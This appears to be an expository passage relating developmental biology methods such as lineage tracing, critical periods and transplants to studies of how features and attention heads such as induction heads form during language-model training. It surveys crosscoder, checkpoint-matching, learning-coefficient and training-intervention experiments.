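A network counterpart of Perturb-seq would perturb each feature in one layer and record the change in every feature of a later layer and in the output, over many prompts. The results would form a table with a row for each perturbed feature and a column for each later-layer feature. With 100,000 features in each layer, the averages over prompts alone would fill ten billion cells, or about 40 gigabytes at four bytes each, which is large but manageable.

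Researchers could then group features with similar rows. If removing an unlabelled feature changed the same later features as removing those for Texas and California, this would suggest that it also represents a state. Researchers could test this by swapping it into the Dallas prompt. Before grouping features, they would have to exclude perturbations that damage the model in general, since these might resemble each other for that reason alone.

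Researchers already have several pieces of such an experiment: dictionaries of features, ways to remove them, and attribution patching, which estimates the effects with little compute but unreliably. Hu and colleagues covered whole models, but judged each mutation only by the text it produced. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) comes closer to the right readout. It ablates the same feature in different contexts, compares the downstream effects, and argues that a feature can make a coherent contribution without always favouring the same words. Combining complete coverage, full profiles and clustering in a large language model is still best regarded as a proposal.

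The kinds of text used would matter as much as the number of features. Replogle and colleagues found that the groupings of genes had a correlation of 0.82 between two screens of the leukaemia cells, but only 0.37 between the leukaemia cells and cells from the retina. Hu and colleagues likewise found that their maps for Python and Java prompts were more similar to each other than to the maps for descriptive texts, so features that group together on code may not do so on stories.

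## Tracing how parts and functions arise in training

The network screens described so far examine a finished model, so they can show what a feature does but not when it formed or what came before it. Developmental biologists study the corresponding question by following cells as an organism grows.

### Marking cells and finding their descendants

In lineage tracing, a biologist marks a cell and later identifies all its descendants. Fate mapping is coarser because the biologist marks a region of an early embryo and sees which tissues it forms. Walter Vogt did this in the 1920s by staining patches of amphibian embryos with harmless dyes. A fate map shows what a region normally becomes. Biologists have to move its cells to another part of the embryo to find out what else they could become.

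Sulston's team could trace the cell lineage of the worm *C. elegans* without dye because the worm is transparent, and they completed the lineage in 1983. A hermaphrodite produces 1,090 body cells, of which 131 die at predictable points, leaving 959 in the adult. The pattern hardly varies between worms, so biologists can name a cell by its ancestry and find the same cell in another animal.

Most animals are opaque and develop less predictably, so researchers now write the marks into DNA. In 2016 Aaron McKenna and colleagues gave zebrafish embryos a stretch of DNA that CRISPR cut repeatedly during early development. Each repair left a small scar that the cell's descendants inherited. If two adult cells share scars a and b, and a third has only a, the first two probably share a more recent ancestor with each other than with the third. The researchers could therefore reconstruct much of the family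 tree from the adult cells alone.

### Fixed neurons, changing functions

A network's neurons don't divide or move, so neuron 1,203 of layer 5 is the same neuron in every checkpoint. Its function can change, though, and a function can also pass to other neurons or disappear. In biological lineage tracing, two cells are sisters because one cell divided to produce them, even if only one becomes a nerve cell. No such event connects a function at one checkpoint with a function at the next, so the researcher has to infer the connection from resemblance and decide how much resemblance is enough.

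The simplest approach is to record what one neuron responds to at successive checkpoints. This could test Cammarata's claim that a neuron's function branches into related cases, and Olah's suggestion that neurons with similar functions compete during training.

Features are harder to follow because each sparse autoencoder numbers its dictionary entries in its own order. Entry 500 at one checkpoint does not correspond to entry 500 at the next unless the researcher links the two dictionaries.

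### One dictionary for several checkpoints

A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder that uses one list of features for several sets of activations. Researchers at Anthropic introduced it in 2024 to compare layers and models. *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (Ge, Shu and colleagues, 2025) adapted it to compare checkpoints.

The crosscoder reads the activations x₁, x₂ and so on that the checkpoints produce on the same token, and computes a single set of feature strengths. In the simplest version,

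f = max(0, W₁x₁ + W₂x₂ + … + b)

It then rebuilds each checkpoint's activation separately. Every feature has its own direction at every checkpoint, so the reconstruction for checkpoint t is

x̂ₜ = f₁d₁ₜ + f₂d₂ₜ + … + bₜ

where d₁ₜ is the direction of feature 1 at checkpoint t. The length of that direction dates the feature. If the early model has no counterpart to feature 1, a long direction there would spoil the reconstruction and add to the sparsity penalty, so training shrinks it almost to nothing. A feature with lengths of 0.02 at step 512, 0.6 at step 2,000 and 1.0 at step 10,000 would therefore have appeared between steps 512 and 2,000.

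Ge and colleagues tested this interpretation by training simple classifiers to detect, from one checkpoint's activations, whether a given feature was active. The classifiers made more errors where the feature's direction was shorter, with an average correlation of −0.87 between length and error.

Ge and colleagues applied the method to Pythia, a family of open language models whose developers published 154 checkpoints of each model. They studied one middle layer in each of two models, with 160 million and 6.9 billion parameters, using 32 checkpoints that included all 20 from before step 10,000. Some features existed before training began, weakened abruptly and recovered around step 128, then slowly declined. Most others began to form around step 1,000 of 143,000. By then the models had learned how often single tokens and pairs of tokens occur, and their loss was close to the lowest achievable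 from those frequencies alone. Ge and colleagues propose that a model learns these frequencies before it builds most of its features.

Features that respond to the previous token arose at about steps 1,000 to 5,000. Induction features, which respond when a phrase starts to repeat, mostly arose between steps 10,000 and 100,000. If "the cat" has appeared and the text later returns to "the", these features help the model predict "cat". The order makes sense because induction relies on information about previous tokens. Complexity in general is a poor guide to timing, however. A language model's complexity ratings for 100 features had a correlation of only 0.31 with the step at which each feature peaked.

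The two-phase pattern recurred in two Pythia models trained from other random seeds and in a replication of GPT-2.

Ge and colleagues also tested which features mattered for choosing the verb in sentences such as "The teachers near the desk are". Ablating a few dozen features was enough to disrupt the choice. Features for plural nouns appeared first in training, followed by features for the phrase between noun and verb. Three features of the second kind were each the largest contributor at different points in training, so a model's behaviour can stay much the same while the parts that produce it change.

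### When a feature starts to matter

A model may represent something long before it uses it, and the length of a direction measures only the representation. Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, dated features by their effect on the model's answers instead. They trained crosscoders on two or three checkpoints at a time and estimated how much ablating each feature would harm the choice of a grammatical verb. They then computed each checkpoint's share of the effect:

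share at checkpoint 1 = |effect at 1| / (|effect at 1| + |effect at 2| + |effect at 3|)

For example, a feature for plural nouns that denote people had a share of 0.02 after Pythia-1B had read 1 billion tokens, 0.68 after 4 billion and 0.30 after 286 billion, so its influence was greatest at the middle checkpoint. The shares do not measure the size of the effects, since three tiny effects can produce the same shares as three large ones. Bayazit and colleagues therefore concentrated on the features with the largest effects.

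At 1 billion training tokens, the important features included detectors for particular pieces of words, such as "-ans" in "vans" and "-ists" in "elitists". Later features responded to broader classes, such as prepositions or nouns formed from verbs. Accuracy rose from near chance at 128 million tokens to above 90% at 4 billion, then levelled off. New features continued to gain influence after that, which accuracy alone would not have shown.

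Early in the training of BLOOM, a multilingual model, a detector for main verbs responded only to English. By the end of training, the most important features for English, French, Spanish and Portuguese overlapped much more than before. Hindi and Arabic shared fewer features, and most of those Hindi shared with other languages were for punctuation.

The effects are estimated from gradients, and people labeled the features after looking at examples. The overall trend from word pieces to grammar is therefore easier to trust than any one feature's label or when it appeared in training.

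### Continuity that comes from the dictionary

A crosscoder computes each feature's strength once for all checkpoints, so the late model's activations help determine when a feature counts as active in the early one. This can make two different functions look like one. Suppose the early model detects words ending in "s" and the late model detects plural nouns. The two detectors agree on most text, so a single feature can reconstruct both fairly well, with a long decoder vector at each checkpoint. A researcher would label it "plural nouns" and conclude that the feature had been there from the start, although the early model responds to "bus" and misses "mice".

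Ge and colleagues argue that crosscoders should not merge unrelated features, because this would worsen the reconstruction and produce entries with several meanings, which they did not find. This argument is convincing for unrelated features, but merging does much less harm when two functions overlap as heavily as these. Bayazit and colleagues warn that it would be easy to "falsely alias features into stable or humanlike conceptual spaces". One could check for this directly by running the early checkpoint alone on words such as "bus" and "mice", where the two descriptions conflict.

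The dictionary can also make one continuous function look like a series of separate features. Ge and colleagues found three features that responded to long stretches of repeated text, each vanishing during training as the next appeared. Larger dictionaries divided this function among more features, but each checkpoint after step 2,000 still had almost exactly one of them. The function was therefore present throughout, although its pattern of activation may have shifted slightly. The number of features that seem to appear and vanish depends partly on the size of the dictionary.

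In *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training*, Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024) trained an autoencoder on the first checkpoint, then started each later checkpoint's autoencoder from the finished weights of the previous one. Each later autoencoder needed at most a twentieth of the first one's training data, and an entry could keep its number from one checkpoint to the next. Entry 20,242 for Pythia-410M at first responded to "firm" in any sense, including "a firm mattress", but at the end of training it responded only to firms in the sense of companies.

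Features for single words existed at step 0. This is less surprising than it sounds, because even an untrained model gives each token its own random vector, so all occurrences of "century" start out with something in common. Features for broader concepts, such as user authentication, formed during training. To measure this, Xu and colleagues took the 25 examples that most activated a feature in the final model and compared their activations at earlier checkpoints:

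progress = average similarity among the 25 examples − average similarity among random examples

For most concepts this measure rose gradually, but Ge and colleagues found both gradual and abrupt cases. Because the measure is applied backward from the finished model, it cannot detect a feature that formed early and later disappeared.

Xu and colleagues also found that a feature's direction often kept rotating after its meaning had settled. A steering direction taken from one checkpoint may therefore not work at another, even if the feature means the same thing at both.

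Starting each autoencoder from the previous one could preserve features that a fresh autoencoder would not find. Xu and colleagues therefore repeated the procedure backwards, from the final checkpoint to the first, and found the same overall trends. This supports their account of those trends, but not the history of each numbered entry. They accept that strictly tracking the earliest features is not feasible, partly because features merge and change their meaning.

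### Matching separate dictionaries

Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Features have life history. And we should care*, avoided built-in continuity by training each checkpoint's autoencoder independently. They ran the checkpoints on the same text, calculated how strongly each early feature's activations correlated with each later feature's, and chose the one-to-one pairing with the highest total. Suppose that two early features, A and B, have these correlations with two later ones:

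| | Later feature X | Later feature Y |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| B | 0.75 | 0.20 |

Starting with the best single match would pair A with X and leave B with Y, for a total of 1.00. Pairing A with Y and B with X gives 1.45. The choice also changes the features' recorded history, because Stecher and colleagues accept a match only at 0.5 or above. The match between B and Y falls below that threshold, so the first pairing would count B as having disappeared and Y as new, while the second counts both A and B as surviving.

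They applied this to seven checkpoints of Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M and found 51 features in the smaller model and 49 in the larger one that stayed matched in at least four of the six checkpoints after step 0. They call these features carriers. By step 1,000, 37 of the carriers in the smaller model and 29 in the larger one already existed. Carriers appear early partly by definition, because a feature must appear by step 40,000 to be present at four checkpoints, but the definition does not require them to appear by step 1,000.

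Removing all the carriers together raised the loss by 0.90 in the smaller model and 0.52 in the larger one. Removing a similar number of comparable features that had not persisted raised it by 0.57 and 0.14. The difference is clear in the larger model, but the uncertainty ranges overlap in the smaller one. In the smaller model, almost all of the increase came from removing 19 carriers with no clear meaning, which responded to things like encoding errors and fragments of Chinese, Japanese or Korean characters. Removing the 32 more interpretable carriers had almost no effect. Features that persist may therefore be important for the model's performance even if a person would not find them informative.

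Separately trained dictionaries also tend to make features seem to disappear when they haven't. Two autoencoders trained on the same checkpoint disagree in part, so a feature without a match may still be in the model. Stecher and colleagues also count a feature as alive only if it fires on at least 0.5% of their sample, so a narrow feature that slips from 0.6% to 0.4% is counted as dead even though it still fires. This may contribute to their finding that features with broad responses at step 1,000 were far more likely to last. A feature's history is more credible if a crosscoder and separately trained dictionaries agree on it, because their errors tend to run in opposite directions.

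### Stages in the shape of the loss

Researchers can also look for stages of development without any dictionary. The local learning coefficient, a quantity from a branch of statistics called singular learning theory, measures how precisely a network's weights have to be set. Imagine changing the weights slightly in every possible way and keeping only the changes that raise the loss by less than ε. As ε gets smaller, fewer settings survive. The coefficient λ describes how quickly their volume shrinks:

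volume ≈ constant × ε^λ

For small ε, the volume of weight settings that raise the loss by less than ε is roughly proportional to ε^λ, where λ is the local learning coefficient. Suppose a network has two weights, and let w₁ and w₂ be the changes to them. If the loss rises by w₁² + w₂², these settings fill a circle of area πε, so λ is 1. If the second weight makes no difference and the loss rises by w₁² alone, they fill a strip of width 2√ε, so λ is ½. A low coefficient means that much of the network could change without raising the loss much. The coefficient usually rises when training builds a mechanism that needs particular weights. Researchers estimate it in a large network by taking many small random steps around the current weights and measuring the average increase in loss.

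In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) followed the coefficient through the training of a small language model with two attention layers and no MLP layers. They used flat points in its curve to divide training into stages, then compared the stages with the model's behaviour. The model first learned common pairs of tokens, then longer phrases, and later formed the attention heads that perform induction. The loss curve alone gave little sign of these stages. The match in timing is evidence that the coefficient responds to real changes, but a single number for the whole model can't show which heads caused them.

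Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, calculated the local learning coefficient for one head at a time, holding the other weights fixed. They also calculated it on particular kinds of text, such as computer code. Heads that ended up with different jobs had different curves over training, so the researchers could see when the heads diverged and which data each had specialised in. This is quite close to how an embryologist follows cells as they differentiate, and it works because a head, like a neuron, keeps its place in the network throughout training.

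Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Embryology of a Language Model*, took the comparison further with the same small model. Their counterpart of a cell is a token in its context, and their counterpart of its gene activity is a list of 16 numbers called susceptibilities, one for each attention head. To obtain one, they make small random changes to the weights and measure, roughly,

susceptibility = −covariance(overall rise in loss from changes to the head, extra rise in loss on this token)

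A negative number means that changes to the head that harm the model in general harm its prediction of this token even more, so the head probably supports that prediction. A positive number suggests that the head works against it.

Wang and colleagues plotted the tokens so that those with similar lists were close together. By the end of training, the plot has a long shape that they call a rainbow serpent, with bands for different kinds of token. At step 900 the bands had hardly formed. By step 17,500, the end of the fourth of five stages, the model had its induction circuit, and tokens that repeat an earlier phrase had separated from the rest and thickened the serpent's body. A cluster of spaces and line breaks also split off, which led the researchers to discover that the model had a function for counting spaces. Models trained from four random seeds developed similar shapes.

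This method is useful for finding things to investigate, but the plot makes the anatomy look richer than the measurements support. At the end of training, a single dimension still accounted for 95% of the variation between tokens, mostly reflecting whether the heads as a whole supported or opposed a prediction. The plotting method, UMAP, also distorts large-scale distances, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. Spaces are prominent partly because the model has a small vocabulary in which many spaces are separate tokens. The plot shows how the model treats its text, so a "fin" does not correspond to any one part of the network.

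### Family trees of whole models

Researchers also use "lineage" for descent among models, which is much closer to biological descent. Copying a model's weights and training the copy further produces a real descendant. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) built family trees of models from the records on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. They compared the models' descriptions and other published information and found that related models resembled each other, but that two models made from the same parent tended to be more alike than either was to the parent. This pattern suggests that developers change models in the same directions, since random mutation would not produce it.

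When no records exist, researchers can try to infer a family tree of models from their behaviour. *PhyloLM* (Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri, 2024) treats prompts as genes and the tokens a model replies with as variants of those genes, then measures the genetic distance between models. The resulting trees largely recover known families. However, two models may also answer alike because they learned from similar text or because one learned from the other's output, and neither requires shared weights. Family trees also don't show how a feature or head arose within one model.

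### Tracers in the training data

In other experiments, researchers mark the training data and look for the mark in the trained model. In *Radioactive data*, Sablayrolles, Douze and colleagues (2020) chose a random direction for each class of image and altered the images almost invisibly, so that a network's internal representation of them shifted in that direction. A classifier trained on these images learned weights that were partly aligned with the chosen directions. In a space of 512 dimensions, the cosine between two unrelated directions is typically about 1/√512, or 0.04, so a cosine of 0.2 between the weights and the chosen direction would hardly ever occur by chance.

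Later researchers extended the idea to text. Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) showed in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* that a model trained on another model's text can pick up a detectable trace of a statistical pattern hidden in that text. In *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models*, Meeus and colleagues (2024) inserted made-up sequences into documents and tested whether a model trained on those documents predicted the sequences unusually well. With their small model, the test was reliable only for long sequences repeated many times in training.

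These tests can show that a model learned from particular data, which helps an author who suspects that a company used their work. They are less useful for studying development, because the ease with which a model predicts a planted sentence doesn't show which of its heads or layers learned the sentence, or when. A radioactive tracer, by contrast, lets a doctor see which organ has taken it up.

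## Altering training to test what a structure does

In the Pythia models, features for the previous token form before induction features, which seem to rely on them. But a series of checkpoints can't show that previous-token features make induction possible, because both might simply result from how much text the model has processed. Embryologists face the same problem when they only watch an embryo grow, so they interfere with development. They deprive a young animal of something it normally receives, stop a structure from forming, or transplant tissue from one place to another. Researchers have tried versions of all three on networks.

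### Blurred images and covered eyes

In the early 1960s, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel sewed one eye of young kittens shut for weeks or months. When they reopened it, the kittens could hardly see with that eye, and few neurons in the visual cortex responded to it. Closing an adult cat's eye did not cause this damage. Biologists use the term "critical period" for a time when a temporary deficit has lasting effects.

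In *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017) looked for critical periods in networks that sort small photographs into ten classes. They shrank each image from 32 × 32 pixels to 8 × 8 and enlarged it again, which removed fine detail much as a cataract does. They trained the networks on these blurred images for a chosen number of epochs (passes through the training data), then on sharp images for another 160. If the blur lasted beyond the first 40 to 60 epochs, the finished network's error rate was up to three times that of a network trained only on sharp images. In another experiment, the blur always lasted 40 epochs but began at different times. It did the most damage at around epoch 30, when accuracy would normally still be rising fast, and little or none later.

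Achille and colleagues found similarly shaped curves in studies of kittens that had one eye closed at different ages. The shape alone is weak evidence, since many processes could make sensitivity rise and then fall. The comparison is more convincing across different kinds of deficit. Networks first trained on upside-down images or shuffled labels recovered fully, and adult humans also adapt to an inverted view. Replacing the images with random noise did less lasting harm than blurring them. A network learns to do without fine detail when trained on blurred images, whereas it learns nothing about images from noise. Similarly, a period in darkness can lengthen a cat's critical period and do less harm than other kinds of deprivation.

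However, each kitten had one good eye, while the network had no second source of sharp images, so its deficit was more like closing both eyes. *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks* (Kleinman, Achille and Soatto, 2023) points out that closing both eyes does less damage to kittens than closing one.

Blurred vision is also normal in human newborns. *Mimicking Human Visual Development for Learning Robust Image Representations* (2025) describes a hypothesis that this blur is useful because it encourages the visual system to combine information over large areas. Katzhendler and Weinshall (2019), in *Blurred Images Lead to Bad Local Minima*, tested this in simulations and found no advantage in starting with blurred images.

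### Why the damage lasts

Neuroscientists usually attribute the end of a critical period to biochemical changes that make connections harder to alter. Artificial networks have no such changes. Achille and colleagues propose that a network nevertheless loses the ability to redistribute work among its layers. They measured the Fisher information, which is high when small changes to the weights would greatly change the network's predictions:

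Fisher information = average of ‖∂ log p(y|x) / ∂w‖²

Here p(y|x) is the probability that the network assigns to label y for image x, and the average is over images and over labels drawn from the network's own predictions. The total Fisher information rose sharply early in training and then fell, and sensitivity to blur followed a similar course. In networks trained only on sharp images, the middle layers had most of the Fisher information. Blur shifted it towards the last layers, and after a long period of blur it did not shift back. These changes describe the lasting damage well, but the similar timing doesn't show that the loss of Fisher information causes the damage.

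Pawlak (2025), in *On the Occurence of Critical Learning Periods in Neural Networks*, found a simpler influence, the size of the training steps. In the usual set-up, the learning rate η falls by 3% every epoch. After 60 epochs it is about 16% of its starting value (0.97⁶⁰ ≈ 0.16), so the network first receives sharp images when it can take only small steps. Pawlak reproduced the deficit, then reset η to its starting value when the sharp images arrived, which almost closed the gap in accuracy.

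Achille and colleagues had argued against this kind of explanation because they also found a critical period with a constant learning rate. But that rate was 0.001, a fiftieth of the starting rate of their decaying schedule, so the network took small steps throughout training. Pawlak's result suggests that much of the damage is reversible, although restarting the learning rate worked less well when only some image classes had been corrupted.

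The learning rate can't explain every critical period, however. Kleinman and colleagues produced one at a constant rate in deep linear networks, whose layers only multiply and add. Their networks had two pathways, like two eyes. In the simplest version, each pathway has two weights:

output = (a₁a₂ + b₁b₂) × input

Gradient descent changes a₁ in proportion to a₂ times the remaining error, so a pathway that is already strong learns faster. If the researcher blocks pathway b early, pathway a learns the whole task, leaving no error for b to learn from when it reopens. A late block has little effect because both pathways have already learned. Competition between the pathways was stronger in deeper networks.

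Kleinman and colleagues also closed one pathway temporarily while permanently removing one feature from the other. The closed pathway later learned only that feature. Ray Guillery had obtained a similar result in 1972 by closing one eye of an animal and damaging part of the retina in the other. The two-pathway model's final output is still correct, and only the split of features between the pathways has changed. The model therefore explains the loss of one eye better than it explains the damage from blur.

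Critical periods also depend on the task. According to *Do Self-Supervised Speech Models Exhibit the Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition?* (2025), text models do not reproduce human critical-period effects, such as greater difficulty learning a second language later, unless researchers reduce the models' plasticity. One way is to add a loss penalty that makes the model less able to change, as *Investigating Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition through Neural Language Models* (2024) describes.

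### Suppressing syntactic attention

Depriving a network of sharp images can affect many of its parts at once. Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023), in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, instead tried to suppress one structure. They studied BERT, a masked language model that learns by filling in hidden words. Some of its attention heads specialise in grammatical relations. In a sentence about a bird that builds ugly nests, one head might attend from "nests" to "ugly" and another from "nests" to "builds".

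This syntactic attention formed abruptly during training. Soon afterwards, the model became much better at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. To test whether the attention made the difference, Chen and colleagues added a term to the loss:

loss = ordinary loss + λ × (sum of the largest attention weights between grammatically linked words)

A positive λ discourages syntactic attention, and a negative λ encourages it. After 100,000 training steps, the models had these scores:

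| Syntactic attention | Ordinary loss (lower is better) | Grammar test | General language tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Discouraged throughout | 2.02 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Encouraged throughout | 2.39 | 0.74 | 0.59 |
| Discouraged for 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 0.75 | 0.74 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that the model needs syntactic attention to develop its grammatical abilities. In the grammar test, the model chooses between two sentences, so guessing would score 0.5. The model without syntactic attention scored 0.67, so it still learned some grammar, but less than it would have with syntactic attention. General damage to the model probably does not fully explain this, because the model trained with syntactic attention encouraged had a higher loss but normal grammar. However, the penalty may have kept useful information from reaching a word, regardless of which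 structure carried it. Penalising attention to unrelated words at similar distances would help to separate these possibilities.

Briefly suppressing syntactic attention slightly improved the loss, but the improvement was no longer statistically significant after longer training. Chen and colleagues think that syntactic attention competes with another strategy. When they suppressed syntactic attention, this other strategy produced its own sudden improvement at about 6,000 steps. Syntactic attention formed sooner and more strongly than usual if they removed the penalty well before that point, but it never rose suddenly if they waited too long. Removing the penalty while the other strategy was rising produced the worst models.

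### What an induction head needs in order to form

An induction head is an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that followed it. In the earlier example of "the cat", the head attends from the second "the" to "cat". It relies on a previous-token head in an earlier layer, which adds to each position a record of the token before it. The vector at "cat" therefore records that "the" came before it, and the induction head uses that record to find "cat".

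Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, borrowed an idea from optogenetics, in which neuroscientists make chosen neurons sensitive to light so that they can switch them on or off in a living animal. Their counterpart is clamping, which means fixing an activation throughout training while gradient descent adjusts the rest of the network. They trained a small transformer with two attention layers on sequences such as

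A 0 B 1 A

where the letters stand for images of handwritten characters and the digits are labels. The right answer here is 0. Because the labels change at random from one sequence to the next, the network has to match the last character to its earlier occurrence and copy the label.

Many of the eight heads in the second layer became strong induction heads. Removing the strongest one lowered accuracy by only about one percentage point, to around 98%, and that head alone also reached about 98%. Singh and colleagues then trained new networks from the same starting weights, each with only one working head in the second layer. Every head could learn the task alone, but more slowly, so the extra heads sped up learning but weren't necessary for the final result.

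They next asked why induction heads form so suddenly. Using one second-layer head, they supplied parts of the circuit ready-made from the start of training.

| Part supplied | How the loss fell |
|---|---|
| None | Abruptly, over about 200,000 steps |
| Attention to the previous token | Much as before |
| The previous-token head's whole job | Abruptly, over about 75,000 steps |
| Copying the label | Abruptly, over about 50,000 steps |
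| The previous-token head's job and copying | Almost smoothly |
| Everything except copying | Smoothly |

The results suggest that three parts have to develop together: recording the previous token, matching, and copying. A simple example shows why their development looks sudden. Suppose performance depends on a × b × c, with one factor for each part, and each factor starts at 0.1. Doubling one factor raises the product only from 0.001 to 0.002, so progress is almost invisible until all three have grown.

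Clamping also showed why the timing depends on the data. Adding more kinds of character slowed only the learning of matching, and adding more labels slowed only the learning of copying. Either change delays the whole circuit, so the timing of the full network alone would not show which part was slowed. However, the experiment used a small artificial task, and clamping provides a perfect part from the start, which may help the other parts more than the half-formed one they would normally train with.

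### Language models trained not to copy

In 2022 Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic proposed that induction heads lead to a wide range of in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt. They had noticed that the heads form just as this ability improves. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, tested the idea on billion-parameter models.

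Researchers left out of the loss every token that the model could have predicted by copying from an earlier matching pair of tokens. These tokens, 31.7% of the total, stayed in the text. At the end of training, a model trained this way was 66% less accurate at repeating random sequences than an ordinary model. Having fewer tokens in the loss did not cause the drop. At step 5,000, accuracy was 93.7% for the ordinary model, 93.5% for a control with the same number of tokens left out at random, and 13.3% for the treated model.

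Şahin and colleagues then used 34 tasks that require information not in the prompt. For example, after "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt", the model should answer "Cairo". The treated model scored 19.5% on average and the ordinary model 20.6%. In some tasks, an example in the prompt happened to contain the right answer, which the ordinary model could copy. Without such examples, the treated model scored 22.1% and the ordinary model 15.1%. Both models acquired the ability at about the same time, so the ability does not seem to depend on the sudden formation of induction heads.

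The suppression was incomplete. One head in the treated model still matched tokens strongly, compared with 12 of 128 in the ordinary model, and a weak induction circuit might be enough. A stricter version cut repetition accuracy by 89%. When copyable answers were excluded, it did better than the ordinary model on 16 of the 26 tasks with a significant difference, but with standard prompts it did worse on 17 of 24. The main results also come from only one random seed per condition.

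Researchers have also used experiments to identify what in the training data makes induction heads form. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025) found in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* that formation depends strongly on how often and how reliably pairs of tokens repeat. They also predicted when the heads would form, regardless of model size, using an equation based on the length of the texts and the number processed at each training step.

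Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, calculate which data to change. They use susceptibilities, the quantities behind the "rainbow serpent" plot, which measure how a shift in the training data would affect each part of a model:

change in structure = χ × change in data

where χ is the table of susceptibilities. To produce a desired change in structure, they solve this equation in reverse for the smallest suitable change in the data. In a model with 3 million parameters, giving certain tokens more weight in training accelerated the formation of the induction circuit. Giving them less weight delayed or prevented it. They also stunted the "fin" of spaces in the serpent plot, which supports the claim that it reflects a function the model learned.

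In another test, models learned to classify strings of brackets, and two rules fitted the training data perfectly. One rule checks that the brackets are properly nested, and the other checks only that there are as many opening brackets as closing ones. Wang and Murfet shifted the proportion of models that learned each rule by changing the data.

### Transplants, grafts and rewound weights

In the early twentieth century, Hans Spemann exchanged pieces of tissue between newt embryos. At an early stage, tissue that would normally have become skin developed into nervous tissue when he moved it to the region that forms the nervous system. At a later stage, transplanted tissue still developed into what it would have become in its original place, which showed that its fate had become fixed between the two stages.

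The closest experiment on a network would move a component into another network at a particular checkpoint, continue training, and see whether it kept its old function. Most transplants between networks leave out the further training, so they test something else. In 2021 Yamini Bansal and colleagues used model stitching, which joins the early layers of network A to the late layers of network B:

output = late layers of B(stitch(early layers of A(input)))

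They trained only the stitch, a small layer connecting the early layers of A to the late layers of B. If the combined network works well, the late layers of B can use what the early layers of A produce. Networks trained in quite different ways often passed this test. Passing shows that the layers are compatible, but not that their roles were fixed, and the stitch may do some of the computation itself.

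Abhishek Panigrahi and colleagues (2023) moved individual weights. They started with a general language model and a copy that had received further training on one task, then grafted a small selection of the copy's weights into the original:

grafted weight = m × fine-tuned weight + (1 − m) × original weight

Here m is 1 for the selected weights and 0 for the rest. A very small selection could transfer most of the copy's skill. This tests whether the selected weights are sufficient, but since the selection came from a search for the weights that worked best, other selections might have worked too.

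Jonathan Frankle and Michael Carbin (2018) trained a network, deleted its smallest weights, reset the others to their starting values and trained it again. The smaller network often learned as well as the original, but did worse if they gave its remaining weights new random values. They called a smaller network that learned well a winning lottery ticket because its success depended on lucky starting values. Frankle and others later found that, for larger networks, they had to reset the weights to their values from early in training instead. Early training therefore seems to settle something that the smaller network needs, though the experiment doesn't identify a particular part whose function has become fixed.

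A speech experiment comes closer to Spemann's, because it combines a transplant with further learning. In *Lost but not erased*, Plantinga, Moore and colleagues (2026) trained speech-recognition models on one language and then switched them abruptly to another, to simulate children adopted into a new country. The models relearned their lost first language 14% faster than models without the early exposure. This advantage disappeared when the researchers replaced the earliest layers with those of a model that had not changed languages. The early layers therefore seem to preserve the trace of the first language that speeds relearning. Replacing them with the early layers of another "adopted" model would help rule out harm from the swap itself.

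Some evidence suggests that a head's starting weights bias it towards becoming an induction head. Şahin and colleagues copied the output of an early layer, which contained information about previous tokens, from a partly trained model into the same model with its random starting weights. The highest matching score among the later heads rose from 0.076 to 0.122, a weak tendency given that a fully formed induction head can score above 0.8. The heads that matched most strongly were also among the top five at the end of ordinary training. Singh and colleagues' single-head experiments show that a head can become an induction head even if it would have played a minor part in the full network, so its starting weights don't seem to fix its role.

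### Can a structure be a leftover of training?

In *Interpretability Creationism* (The Gradient, 2023), Naomi Saphra, who worked with Chen on syntactic attention, argues for studying how models develop. The title refers to explanations of a finished model that ignore how it formed. She opens with the old European belief that a bird with a cuckoo's egg in its nest was honoured to look after a guest. This explanation made little sense once biologists considered how the cuckoo's behaviour had evolved.

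Saphra suggests several reasons a structure might exist without doing what it appears to do. It may be a side effect of training, or it may be vestigial, like the human tailbone, if it was useful early in training and then lost its original function. Vestigial structures are plausible in language models because the models rely on short, common phrases at first and show more grammatical patterns later.

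One objection is that researchers can find out what a part does now by intervening on it now. William Harvey showed in 1628 that the heart pumps blood around the body, more than two centuries before Darwin published his theory of evolution. Saphra accepts much of this. She names the heart as an organ whose purpose was clear without the theory of evolution, and says that causal claims need interventions. In practice, she proposes only that researchers repeat their analyses on several checkpoints.

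*Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) tracked attention heads in Pythia-14M that help the model use context to interpret ambiguous words. At step 2,000, removing two of these heads together did much more damage than removing either alone. By the end of training, removing such heads did no more damage than removing comparison heads. Ablating such heads in the finished model was enough to show that it no longer depended especially on them, but only the earlier checkpoints showed that it once had.

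The reply is weaker when intervening on the finished model gives a misleading result. Chen and colleagues describe a vestigial structure that has become so entangled with later ones that the model can't easily recover from losing it. Suppose a head raises the score for a plural verb by 2, and a component formed later lowers it by 2 on the same inputs, so that together they have no effect. If a researcher removes only the head, the later component still lowers the score by 2, and the head looks useful. Removing both would show that the pair is dispensable, but the researcher has to think of testing them together. An early checkpoint in which the head worked alone would be a good clue to try this.

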